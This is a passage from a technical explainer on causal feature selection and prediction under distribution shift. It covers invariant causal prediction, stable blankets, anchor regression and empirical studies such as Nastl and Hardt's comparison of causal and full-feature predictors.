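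X = C + H + ε_X,  Y = X + 2H + ε_Y.

Smoking is the only observed parent of lung damage, but it fails the invariance test because the regression of damage on smoking has a slope of 5/3 in both regions but intercepts that differ by 4/3. The empty set also fails, because average damage differs between the regions. The price score C passes alone, since damage equals C plus noise unrelated to price and region. Price and smoking together also pass, with the predictor 2X − C, where X is smoking. The intersection of the passing sets therefore contains only the price score, which affects lung damage only through smoking.

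Peters and colleagues give a graph of this kind, but they also prove that the intersection of all invariant sets contains only *ancestors* of the outcome, meaning its direct or indirect causes, even if there are hidden variables. They add the environment to the graph as a variable that affects whatever the interventions target, and they assume faithfulness. The proof starts from any invariant set and removes a non-ancestor that affects no other member of the set. The remaining set is still invariant, so repeating this step eventually leaves an invariant set of ancestors, and the intersection can't contain anything outside that set.

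A new cough questionnaire doesn't affect a predictor built on a set of ancestors, but that predictor may still be poor. In this example, the price score has a risk of 11, compared with 13 for predicting the average for everyone, 5 for the causal coefficient of smoking and 3 for 2X − C. All of these risks except the 13 stay the same when prices change. If an advertising campaign raises smoking by t, the risk of the price score rises to 11 + t², because the campaign doesn't change its predictions. The risk of 2X − C rises to 3 + t², and only the causal coefficient's risk stays the same.

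Peters and colleagues also propose a weaker test for systems with hidden confounders. It checks only whether some coefficients give residuals with the same distribution in every environment, and it allows the residuals to depend on the covariates. The original 95% guarantee holds again if the environment is unrelated to the hidden causes and the outcome's noise. In the example, Y − X and Y − C each have the same distribution in both regions, so smoking and price each pass on their own, and the method returns nothing instead of the wrong variable. The test can identify more parents when the environments differ more. If one environment adds independent random disturbances to all the covariates, it identifies every parent.

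Least squares can't find the right coefficients under confounding, so the analyst has to try a grid of values. The grid grows exponentially with the number of covariates.

### When the outcome's own equation changes

Suppose the second hospital introduces a drug that lowers everyone's lung damage by 1. In the original clinic example, with smoking, damage and cough, the average residual then differs between the hospitals for every subset: by 1 for smoking, 1/2 for smoking and cough together, and 1/3 for cough alone. With enough data, no subset passes the test, so the output is empty.

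An empty output contains no false causal claim, but it doesn't help the analyst choose a predictor. Predicting the first hospital's average for everyone has a risk of 3 at the hospital with the drug, while the old predictor from smoking and cough has a risk of 0.75 there by the growth law. The analyst should therefore check whether the output is empty because no subset passed, because the empty set passed, or because several subsets passed with no covariate in common.

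Peters and colleagues suggest allowing for rare changes to the outcome's equation by assuming that at most V environments have such a change, without saying which. A subset of predictors then passes if it is invariant across all but at most V environments. This also makes it easier for effects of the outcome to pass. If only one of ten hospitals has changed its questionnaire and V is 1, the test can leave out that hospital, and the subset containing smoking and cough passes.

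### When the fitted curve is wrong

The true parents can fail an invariance test if the test assumes the wrong function class. Suppose a health score rises as body weight departs from its ideal value in either direction, so that Y = X² + ε, where X is the departure and both X and ε have variance 1. Patients at one hospital have the ideal weight on average, and those at another are on average 1 unit above it. Straight lines fitted to these two groups have slopes of 0 and 2, so a test that assumes a linear model rejects weight even though it is the true parent.

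Often every other subset fails as well and the output is empty. But suppose the clinic also has a blood test that measures the health score with a noise variance of only 0.01. A regression on the blood test has a slope of 0.997 at the first hospital and 0.999 at the second, and with 500 patients at each, the invariance test will rarely detect the difference. The blood test then passes, both alone and together with weight, and the method returns it as the only cause. The resulting predictor has a risk of about 0.01. If a laboratory recalibration shifts the blood test's readings by t, the risk rises by about t², so the predictor becomes worse than the correct curve, whose risk is 1, at a shift of about 1. The theorem about ancestors doesn't rule out this mistake, because it assumes a perfect invariance test that compares the whole conditional distribution of the outcome.

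Peters and colleagues found signs of misfit in data on 6,170 yeast genes. They looked for genes that affect other genes and checked the results against experiments that deleted single genes. They kept a target gene only if at least one subset fitted well, with a p-value above 0.1. Six of the eight remaining predictions were correct, compared with 9% expected from random guessing. When they lowered the threshold to 0.01, only 9 of 21 were correct. A subset that barely passes may therefore be a sign that the model is wrong.

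A flexible regression reduces the risk of misfit. The analyst can fit a curve to the pooled data, or a logistic regression if the outcome is yes-or-no, and compare the residuals between environments. *Model-based causal feature selection for general response types* (Kook, Saengkyongam and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to categories, counts and survival times that are only partly observed. The method tests whether the score residuals, which also appear in distributional anchor regression, are related to the environment after accounting for the covariates. The analyst no longer has to treat an ordered grade as a number with additive noise, but the model for the outcome can still be wrong.

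### Accepted sets as predictors

The intersection suits causal claims because each extra subset that passes can only shorten the list, so weak evidence leads to fewer claims. For prediction, this caution can exclude useful covariates. If the clinic records both cigarettes smoked and nicotine in the blood, and the two are nearly interchangeable, each may pass without the other. The intersection is then empty, although either covariate would predict well.

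Raj, Gresele and colleagues (2019), in *Orthogonal Structure Search for Efficient Causal Discovery from Observational Data*, note that the intersection of the subsets that pass an invariance test is often empty in practice. Peters and colleagues studied what determines whether someone earns a bachelor's degree, using data on 4,739 American pupils split by distance to the nearest four-year college. Of 8,192 subsets of predictors, 1,565 passed the invariance test. The pupil's test score and whether the father had a degree were the only variables whose confidence intervals excluded zero.

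Rojas-Carulla and colleagues instead use the most accurate subset among those that pass the invariance test. This recovers useful effects that the intersection discards, but a weak test can now make the choice riskier rather than more cautious. Each extra subset that passes is another candidate, and the unsafe candidates are often the most accurate.

The table compares the two rules in the clinic example, where X is smoking and Z is cough. The second hospital differs from the first by fixed amounts, and the samples are large. The last column shows the risk of the most accurate subset after a new questionnaire adds 4 points to every cough score.

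| Difference at the second hospital | Subsets that pass | Intersection | Most accurate subset | Its risk after the new questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All four | Empty | X and Z | 4.5 |
| Smoking +2 | X; X and Z | X | X and Z | 4.5 |
| Smoking +2, cough score +1 | X; Z | Empty | Z | 7.8 |
| Cough score +4 | Empty set; X | Empty | X | 1 |
| Smoking +2, cough score +4 | X | X | X | 1 |

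The intersection never contains cough, but it is empty in three of the five cases. In those cases the clinic would predict the same damage for everyone, with a risk of 2 that grows when smoking shifts. The most accurate subset is safe only in the last two rows, where the hospitals' questionnaires differ enough for the test to reject every subset that contains cough. In the third row, the changes in smoking and cough cancel in the prediction from cough alone, as in the earlier example of two hospitals.

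Small samples cause the same problem even when the questionnaires do differ. Suppose the second hospital's questionnaire adds 0.2 points and each hospital has 100 patients. A test at the 5% level on the average residuals of (X + Z)/2 then misses the difference about five times in six.

The stable blanket would be the ideal choice because, under faithfulness, no set that stays invariant after deployment predicts better. But Kühne and colleagues point out that, even with unlimited data from the training environments, the most accurate subset that passes the invariance test may not be the stable blanket.

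Pfister and colleagues' *stabilized regression* averages over subsets of predictors instead of choosing one. It gives weight only to subsets that pass the invariance test and predict well enough, and it sets the accuracy threshold by resampling the data. Kühne and colleagues adapt it to yes-or-no outcomes.

Averaging limits the damage from choosing the wrong one of several similar subsets. Suppose two nurses score the same coughing fit and their scores nearly coincide. A predictor that uses smoking and either score has a risk of 0.5. If the clinic uses only one nurse's score and that nurse later adds 4 points to every patient's score, the risk rises to 4.5. If it averages the two predictors, each score has a coefficient of 1/4, and the same change raises the risk to only 1.5. But averaging doesn't make up for missing environments. In the second row of the table, smoking alone has twice the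 error of smoking and cough together. With enough data, smoking alone fails the accuracy threshold, and the average reduces to the unsafe predictor that uses both.

Testing all subsets also quickly becomes impractical, since 30 covariates have over a billion subsets. Peters and colleagues suggest first selecting a shorter list of good predictors. If this list contains all the parents with probability at least 95%, the overall guarantee falls from 95% to 90%. Raj and colleagues avoid the search by testing each covariate once, adjusting for all the others. Their method needs only one environment, but it assumes that the outcome affects none of the covariates. In the clinic, it would accept cough as a cause because cough has a coefficient of 1/2 in the regression on both covariates.

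### Stable sets in graphs with hidden variables

An analyst who knows the graph, including which variables share a hidden cause, can find an invariant set from it without testing. *Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles* draws a two-headed arrow between any two observed variables with a hidden common cause and calls a group of variables linked by chains of these arrows a *district*.

In the smoking example with prices, dust puts smoking and lung damage in the same district. The Markov blanket then includes the other members of the outcome's district, the districts of the outcome's children, and the parents of all these districts. Here it consists of smoking and the price score. Because the regions change only prices, this set is also the stable blanket, and its predictor is 2X − C.

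The result requires that no intervention act directly on the outcome's district. An advertising campaign acts on smoking, which is in that district, and so raises the risk of 2X − C to 3 + t². Without hidden variables, it is enough that no intervention acts directly on the outcome itself.

Hidden variables can also expose an effect that nobody disturbs directly. Suppose pollen P, which the clinic doesn't measure, causes both coughing and sneezing:

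Z = Y + P,  Q = P + W.

Here Q is a sneezing score, and P and W are independent noise terms with variance 1. Sneezing helps interpret the cough, because a patient who also sneezes may be coughing from pollen. The best predictor from all three covariates is (X + 2Z − Q)/3, and its risk is 0.33. If a new form adds t to every sneezing score, the risk rises by t²/9. For shifts larger than 1.2, it exceeds the risk of using smoking and cough alone.

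To restore invariance, the clinic has to drop either sneezing or cough. Dropping sneezing leaves smoking and cough, with a constant risk of 0.5. Dropping cough makes sneezing useless, which leaves only smoking, with a constant risk of 1. In general, a chain of two-headed arrows from a disturbed variable to a child of the outcome can be cut in several places, and each cut may give a different invariant set. *Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles* therefore refers to a single stable blanket only when all the cuts lead to the same set. Otherwise, it suggests cutting as far from the outcome as possible, since this tends to keep more informative variables.

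In graphs with feedback, the analyst has to treat all the variables in a loop as a unit. If an intervention reaches any member of a loop that contains a child of the outcome, the analyst drops the whole loop and everything it affects. The outcome's own loop must be free of interventions. In one example with ten covariates, the Markov blanket has eight members and the stable blanket has three.

### Finding the parents from a single environment

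An analyst with data from only one environment can test a different property of the parents. If damage is a function of its parents plus independent noise, the residuals of the correct regression don't depend on the parents. *Structural restrictions in local causal discovery* (Bodik and Chavez-Demoulin, 2023) uses this property to search for the causes of one chosen outcome, with hardly any assumptions about how the other variables arise.

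For each non-empty subset of covariates, the method fits a flexible regression and tests whether the residuals are independent of the covariates and whether every covariate contributes to the prediction. It returns the covariates that appear in every subset that passes. If the outcome has at least one parent, no hidden confounder links it to its parents, and each test has a 5% error rate, there is at least an 85% chance that the method returns only parents. The proof assumes that the regression on the true parents recovers their function exactly, which is realistic only in large samples.

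A covariate that is an effect of the outcome usually fails the test when the relations are nonlinear, because regressing the outcome on it leaves residuals that depend on it. Whether the method finds all the parents depends on how their effects combine. If smoking and air pollution are independent and damage is their sum plus noise, regressing damage on either one leaves residuals independent of it, so each passes alone and the intersection of the passing sets is empty. If smoking also makes pollution more harmful, so that damage includes the product of the two, the spread of the residuals from smoking alone depends on how much a patient smokes, and neither cause passes alone. Bodik and Chavez-Demoulin prove that, for independent parents and under a technical condition on the function, a subset of the parents passes exactly when the function can be written as the effect of that subset plus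 the effect of the remaining parents. In a fully linear system, the method identifies at most one parent.

They also offer a version that picks the subset with the best combined score for independence and significance. In large samples, this version finds the right set if only the true parents pass, but it isn't guaranteed to do so if several subsets pass.

The method can still avoid returning false parents when a confounder is hidden. Suppose dust is unobserved, affects both smoking and lung damage, and is unrelated to pollution. Suppose also that damage is the sum of a term from dust and smoking, a term from pollution, and noise. Pollution alone then leaves independent residuals and passes the test. Because the method returns only the predictors shared by every set that passes, it returns either pollution, which is a true parent, or nothing.

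However, the resulting predictor omits smoking, which can increase its risk. Suppose damage is the sum of smoking X, pollution, 2H and noise, where H is hidden dust exposure and X = H + ε_X, and that H, ε_X and the noise each have variance 1. Predicting from pollution alone then gives a risk of 11, which rises by t² when smoking shifts by t. Using both smoking and pollution with their causal coefficients would give a constant risk of 5. The protection also requires the effects to be additive. If dust makes pollution more harmful, pollution alone no longer passes the invariance test, and this result no longer rules out false causes. The interactions that help the method identify observed parents can therefore remove its protection when one of the interacting causes is hidden.

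## How much does a wrong causal set matter on real data?

We know the true causes and the size of every shift in a simulated system, but rarely in a real data set. Researchers can still fit predictors to different sets of covariates in one population and compare their errors in another. On ordinary survey and hospital records, the predictor that uses every covariate has usually had the lowest error. A predictor that used fewer covariates had a lower error on data from a laboratory device, where researchers deliberately disturbed the effects of the outcome.

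### Sixteen prediction tasks

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt made this comparison for 16 yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether someone has diabetes, voted in a presidential election or dies during a hospital stay. The data include national surveys, hospital records and answers from an online learning program. In each task, the models are trained on some groups of people (the training domain) and tested on another group. The table shows five of the tasks.

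| Outcome | New domain | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | New England | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Unemployment | People without a high-school diploma | 26 | 21 | 11 |
| Voting | The South | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| High blood pressure | People who are overweight or obese | 18 | 14 | 5 |
| Death in hospital | Patients insured by Medicare | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

Nastl and Hardt sorted the features using published research, official sources and a doctor's advice. They call a feature causal if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects it. The arguably causal set also includes features that plausibly affect the outcome and features that may both affect it and be affected by it. In five tasks they also found anti-causal features, which are effects of the outcome.

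For diabetes, only four of the 25 features count as causal: sex, education, marital status and former smoking. Obesity, diet and exercise are only arguably causal because diabetes can also affect them, since people with diabetes often change how they live and may gain weight from insulin. High blood pressure and heart disease are anti-causal. The strict set of four therefore leaves out some true causes, and the wider set, which adds the arguably causal features, probably includes some effects. Nastl and Hardt describe both sets as approximations of the true parents and note that hidden confounders may remain.

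For each set of features, they trained tree ensembles, neural networks and several methods designed for robustness. They trained about 42,000 models in total and selected models by accuracy on held-out data from the training domain.

In all 16 tasks, the models with all features were the most accurate in both the training domain and the new one, within the margin of error. Models with the arguably causal set also beat those with the strict set in all 16. In seven tasks, models with the strict set did little more than predict the more common answer for everyone. The choice of features mattered more in some tasks than in others. The out-of-domain accuracies that Nastl and Hardt plot span only about one percentage point for diabetes, but about 20 for income.

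The causal models didn't lose less accuracy in the new domain either. In seven tasks, the drop was significantly smaller with all features than with the strict set. The strict set had the smaller drop only for death in hospital, where its models predicted survival for nearly everyone. That smaller drop doesn't show whether the mechanisms are stable, because the accuracy of a model that always predicts survival depends only on the death rate. If 10% of patients die in the training domain and 12% in the new one, its accuracy falls from 90% to 88%.

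The anti-causal features most closely match the cough score in the clinic example. Models using only these features predicted no better than a constant in the training domain, and in two of the five tasks they predicted extremely badly in the new domain. Yet adding the features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks. Any shifts in the anti-causal features were too small to cancel their benefit.

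### Could misclassified features explain the result?

Nastl and Hardt trained another 468,000 models to check whether their results depended on how they had sorted the features. They removed the causal features one at a time, and in all but one task, no remaining set beat the full feature set in the new domain. Adding single features to the arguably causal set left accuracy about the same or improved it. They also drew 500 random subsets of the features in each task, and none did significantly better than the full set, except in that same task. The conclusions also held for balanced accuracy, which gives both answers equal weight.

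Testing random subsets can't rule out every combination of mistakes. The task of predicting lead levels in children has seven features and only 128 subsets, but the voting task has 54 features and about 18 quadrillion subsets. Still, if a few unstable features had seriously hurt performance, many random subsets would have left them out and performed better.

The exception was predicting whether a student answers a question correctly. On this task, every subset that outperformed the full feature set left out the skill that the question tests, such as rounding. That skill, the only feature worth dropping, is almost certainly a cause of whether the student answers correctly. Nastl and Hardt have no explanation for this result.

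Algorithms that search for causes did not do better than the researchers' own choice. Invariant causal prediction returned at least one parent in only one of six tasks. The PC algorithm, which infers a graph from tests of conditional independence, did so in four of 14, and FCI, a version that allows for hidden confounders, in one of 14. In all six cases where an algorithm returned parents, the arguably causal set predicted better. The PC algorithm selected occupation and the number of weeks worked in the past year as causes of unemployment, although weeks worked is more plausibly a result of unemployment.

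Eight tasks had enough training domains for methods that learn invariant relations directly. One of these, invariant risk minimisation, learns a transformation of the features for which the same predictor is best in every domain. Another, risk extrapolation, penalises differences in error between domains. None of the five such methods beat a standard model using the arguably causal features in any of the eight tasks. Invariant risk minimisation was indistinguishable from a standard model using one of the causal sets in three tasks, and risk extrapolation was in four. The methods may have found similar features on their own, or may have had little predictive power.

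### The reply

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* that these results don't test the causal theory. They took the three tasks with the largest gaps between causal and full models: income, public health insurance and voting. For each feature, they compared Nastl and Hardt's causal label with how much the feature's relation to the outcome changed between domains.

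Many of the features labeled causal had changed the most, including place of birth and race for income, and age and certain disabilities for public insurance. Many of the other features had barely changed, so a model with all features could use these stable ones, while the causal model relied on unstable ones. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the labels are wrong or that there are hidden confounders.

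A third possibility is that the feature is a true cause, since a true cause's relation to the outcome can change when the distribution of the other causes changes, as in the earlier example where smoking and air pollution became correlated. An unstable relation therefore doesn't prove that the label is wrong, but it does show that the feature, used without the missing causes, lacks the invariance that the guarantee requires.

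The reply also includes a simulation with the equation

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise,

where x is the causal feature, r contains the other features and the noise has variance 1. In training, s = 1. If s stays at 1 in the test data, the model with all features wins, and if s flips to −1, the model with x alone wins. To see where the ranking changes, suppose the features in r average zero and are unrelated to x, and let q be the average of (b·r)². The risk is then 1 + (1 − s)²q with all features and 1 + s²q with x alone, so the full model wins as long as s stays above one half. The relation has to lose half its strength before dropping the other features pays off.

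This simulation is weaker support for causal predictors than it looks. If the equation describes how y arises, the features in r are causes too, and flipping s changes the mechanism that produces y. The simulation then shows that relying on a relation that reverses is harmful, whether or not the relation is causal. Causal effects can also vary by place. Nastl and Hardt give the example of smaller classes, which improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but much less so in California.

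The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Nastl and Hardt write that their findings don't contradict the theory and that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in such data. Their experiments are good evidence that an analyst who picks causal features from the literature will usually lose accuracy on data of this kind. Machlanski and colleagues give a plausible reason for the loss, but they don't show a real data set where the causal features predict better. Their diagnosis also compares outcomes in both domains, and an analyst has no outcomes from the new domain before deploying a model.

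### From average accuracy to the worst case

Most domains in these tasks are groups of people, defined for example by education, region or body weight. Moving between groups is closer to selecting different patients than to intervening on anyone. In the earlier smoking example, when a hospital selected patients by how much they smoked, the error of least squares stayed the same and the causal predictor's error grew. Nastl and Hardt offer a similar explanation. If the domains differ only in how common each combination of features is, the best classifier is the same in all of them, and a flexible model that uses all features comes close to it.

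Worst-case risk depends on the largest shift that could occur, which may be larger than any observed in these tasks. Suppose the clinic tests (X + Z)/2, which uses smoking and cough, at 16 hospitals whose questionnaires differ from its own by less than 1.4 points. This predictor beats the causal one at all 16, but at a 17th hospital with a difference of 4 points, its expected squared error is still 4.5.

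Sixteen wins can also mislead a clinic that cares only about average error. As calculated earlier, the two predictors have the same average error if a questionnaire that moves scores by 4 points turns up with probability 1/8. At that rate, there is about a 12% chance that 16 hospitals in a row all have the old questionnaire. If the 16 tasks were independent draws from the tasks that analysts face, the causal features could win in up to 17% of such tasks and still have at least a 5% chance of losing all 16. But four of the tasks use the same census survey and two use the same hospital database, so they are not independent and the true uncertainty is larger.

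A shift in a covariate can also badly distort a model's predicted probabilities while barely changing its accuracy, because accuracy changes only when the shift pushes someone's predicted probability past the cut-off. Squared error, by contrast, can grow without limit as the covariate shifts.

The evidence therefore favours using all features when a model will be used in another state or on a similar group of people. There is little evidence about what happens when a feature is measured with a new device or when people have a reason to change it.

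### A light tunnel with an opponent

Kühne and colleagues ran an experiment in which an opponent chose the shift. Their light tunnel has a coloured light source, with an infrared and a visible-light sensor at each of three positions. The task was to predict whether the first infrared sensor reads above 12,500. The covariates were the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the four sensor readings at the second and third positions.

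The researchers measured in two rounds to make the third pair of readings effects of the outcome. They first set the colours at random and recorded the outcome. They then adjusted an LED above the third pair of sensors and the angle of a polarising filter in front of them based on the outcome, and measured again. The training data came from three environments with 10,000 observations each. In one, the LED and the filter did not depend on the outcome. In the other two, the LED became brighter and the filter turned by 20 or 50 degrees whenever the outcome was positive. The two changes partly cancelled in the third infrared reading, but it was still higher for positive outcomes and so was a strong predictor.

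The opponent chose environments to make the average prediction as low as possible. It could pick from up to 24 of 49 environments, starting with those most similar to a reference environment. In some environments the LED or filter was switched off, in some the training pattern was stronger, and in a few it was reversed.

The analyst's choice of covariates depended on the graph. In the natural reading of the published graph, the stable blanket contains only the three colours. If background light also affects all the sensors, as the researchers suspect, the blanket also includes the two readings at the second position, because they carry information about that light. The researchers also ran their version of stabilised regression for yes-or-no outcomes on all 128 subsets, without using either graph. Only one subset, the three colours with both readings at the second position, passed the tests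 for both invariance and accuracy.

The predictor that used only the colours had a larger error in the reference environment than the predictors that also used second-position readings. When the opponent could choose from at least five environments, the data-driven predictor had the lowest error, tied with a model that used the same covariates from the start. The opponent could move the average prediction substantially only when the model used all seven covariates. That model had the largest error when the opponent could choose from many environments.

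The mistake in the graph therefore reduced accuracy but didn't make the predictor vulnerable to the opponent. It was a less dangerous mistake than using all covariates. The colours cause the outcome, and leaving out the second-position readings is like ignoring a patient's pollution rating when pollution itself is missing.

The conditions favoured the invariance tests, because the training environments had already disturbed the same two sensors as the opponent would. The opponent was also fairly weak. Only five of the 24 environments it could reach reversed the LED or the filter, and all five used small settings.

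### Anchor regression in intensive care

Hospitals differ in ways that nobody chose to make a predictor fail. For example, doctors give drugs that raise blood pressure to very ill patients, so these drugs are associated with higher mortality, and the strength of that association depends on each hospital's treatment policy. Londschien and colleagues tested whether anchor regression helps with such differences, using records of about 400,000 patients from nine intensive-care databases. Four databases are from the United States (one covers 207 hospitals), three are from Europe and two are from China.

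The models predicted four outcomes: circulatory failure within 8 hours, acute kidney injury within 48 hours, blood lactate 4 hours ahead, and creatinine 24 hours ahead. High lactate is a sign of poor circulation, and high creatinine is a sign of poor kidney function. Each model used 100 to 200 covariates, including treatments, and nobody tried to select the causes among them. The anchor was usually the database.

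They trained on five of six similar databases and tested on the sixth. They used three unusual databases only for testing: a children's hospital in China, a Chinese database of patients with suspected infections, and a group of Chicago hospitals with sparser records. They tested linear models and *anchor boosting*, which applies the anchor penalty to ensembles of decision trees. The robustness theorem for anchor regression doesn't cover anchor boosting.

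With anchor boosting, a suitable penalty lowered the mean squared error for creatinine by around 1% on four databases and around 3% at the children's hospital. The linear version improved by 1% to 3% on three databases. For kidney injury, boosting improved a standard measure for rare events by about 4% at the children's hospital and about 1% on some other databases. The penalty gave no clear benefit on other databases and outcomes.

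To judge whether such gains matter, they asked how many local patients a model trained only on local data would need to match the outside model. On one older Boston database, a suitable penalty for the tree model roughly doubled that number, and the linear version had a similar effect on three other databases. But at the children's hospital, fewer than 100 local patients were enough to match even the penalized outside models for creatinine.

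These gains require a good γ, which was hard to choose in advance. Choosing it by leaving out one training database at a time usually gave a value between 1 and 4, which was too small for the three unusual databases. Theory suggests setting γ from the expected size of the shift, but the best value also depended on the ordinary penalty that keeps coefficients small. In the linear models, raising that penalty tenfold lowered the best γ about tenfold.

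The data also violated some of the theorem's assumptions. The theorem assumes the same noise everywhere, but errors differed between databases by much more than the anchor penalty changed them. The hospital with the largest error was therefore not always the one with the largest shift. Another test used the diagnosis codes that hospitals assign at the end of a stay as the anchor, which violates the assumptions because the codes depend on the patient's condition. The penalty still improved lactate predictions on some databases, so it can help despite this violation.

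Local data soon mattered more than the penalty. Londschien and colleagues distinguish three ranges. With very few local patients, it is best to use the outside model unchanged. With more, it is best to refit it, which for a linear model means minimising

squared error on local patients + α × (squared distance from the outside coefficients).

Ignoring the outside data is best when there are many local patients. For five of the six similar databases, the outside data were as useful as about 1,500 to 15,000 local patients, and they became redundant once there were about 10,000 to 50,000 local patients. At the children's hospital, they were only as useful as about 100 local patients for predicting lactate or creatinine.

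### Causal knowledge with a few local outcomes

A hospital with few local outcomes can't train its own model, but it may be able to choose between existing ones. In their 2026 study of adaptation to a new setting, Kostin and colleagues ask when causal knowledge makes this choice easier. Their main example can be put in clinical terms. Lung damage is the sum of smoking, pollution and noise. It affects a cough score and a breathlessness score, each equal to damage plus its own noise. All noise terms have variance 1. At the new hospital, smoking, pollution and the cough score each receive a direct shift of t, while the breathlessness score receives none.

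| Covariates in the old model | Risk at the new hospital |
|---|---|
| Smoking | 2 + t² |
| Smoking and pollution (parents) | 1 |
| Smoking, pollution and breathlessness (stable blanket) | 1/2 |
| All four | 1/3 + t²/9 |

The full model is best for shifts below 1.2, and the stable blanket is best above that. Suppose the old data come from two hospitals that differ only in smoking. All eight sets that contain smoking then pass an invariance test, and invariant causal prediction would return their intersection, which is smoking alone. Smoking is a true cause, but a predictor that uses only smoking has unlimited worst-case risk because it leaves out pollution. The list of eight sets is more useful than the intersection because it includes the stable blanket.

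The procedure that Kostin and colleagues propose uses local outcomes to narrow down such a list.

1. Fit a regression to half of the local cases, and keep the old models whose predictions are close enough to it. If none are, use the local regression.
2. On the other half, combine the remaining models into a weighted average and drop those that are far from it. Repeat until no more drop out.

The first step limits the harm the old data can do, because the result is never much worse than that of a local regression. For two models whose risks differ by Δ, the second step needs on the order of 1/Δ local cases, the rate described earlier, whereas picking the model with the lower error may require on the order of 1/Δ². If Δ is 0.1, that is 10 cases compared with 100, ignoring constants. The guarantee also requires a minimum number of local cases, which grows slightly faster than the number of covariates.

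The benefit of causal knowledge depends on the size of the shift. Kostin and colleagues simulated the example with four and with eight local cases, using three lists of candidate sets. The shortest list had two sets, the stable blanket and all four covariates, and required knowing the graph and which variables shift. The second had the eight sets that pass the invariance test, and the third had all 16 subsets. All three lists led to the full model for small shifts and to the stable blanket for large shifts. For intermediate shifts, four cases were too few to reject the bad models, and longer lists generally gave higher error. With eight cases, the differences between lists were much smaller.

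Incomplete knowledge of the graph also weakens the guarantee for large shifts. A large shift separates the invariant sets from the rest, but not from one another. The parents and the stable blanket differ in risk by 1/2 however large t is. If both are on the list, the theorem guarantees only a risk close to the higher of the two. An analyst who knows the graph and the shifted variables can leave the parents off the list.

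Even knowing the complete graph may not shorten the list much if the analyst also wants the best model for small shifts. Kostin and colleagues construct a linear system in which every subset of the covariates is the best choice for some shift, so the list must include them all. In another system, all covariates but one are causes and only one variable shifts, but a list for ten covariates needs at least 513 of the 1,024 subsets.

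The researchers also tested the procedure on a light tunnel, predicting a sensor reading after a strong disturbance that the three training environments did not contain. Least squares on the pooled training data had the largest error, followed by anchor regression and then invariant causal prediction. The new procedure had a low error with few local cases, although its two tuning constants were set by a rule of thumb that the theorem doesn't cover. In a second test, on the activity of ten genes, no set of covariates passed the invariance test. The procedure then had to start from all 512 subsets of the nine covariates and choose between them using only the local outcomes.
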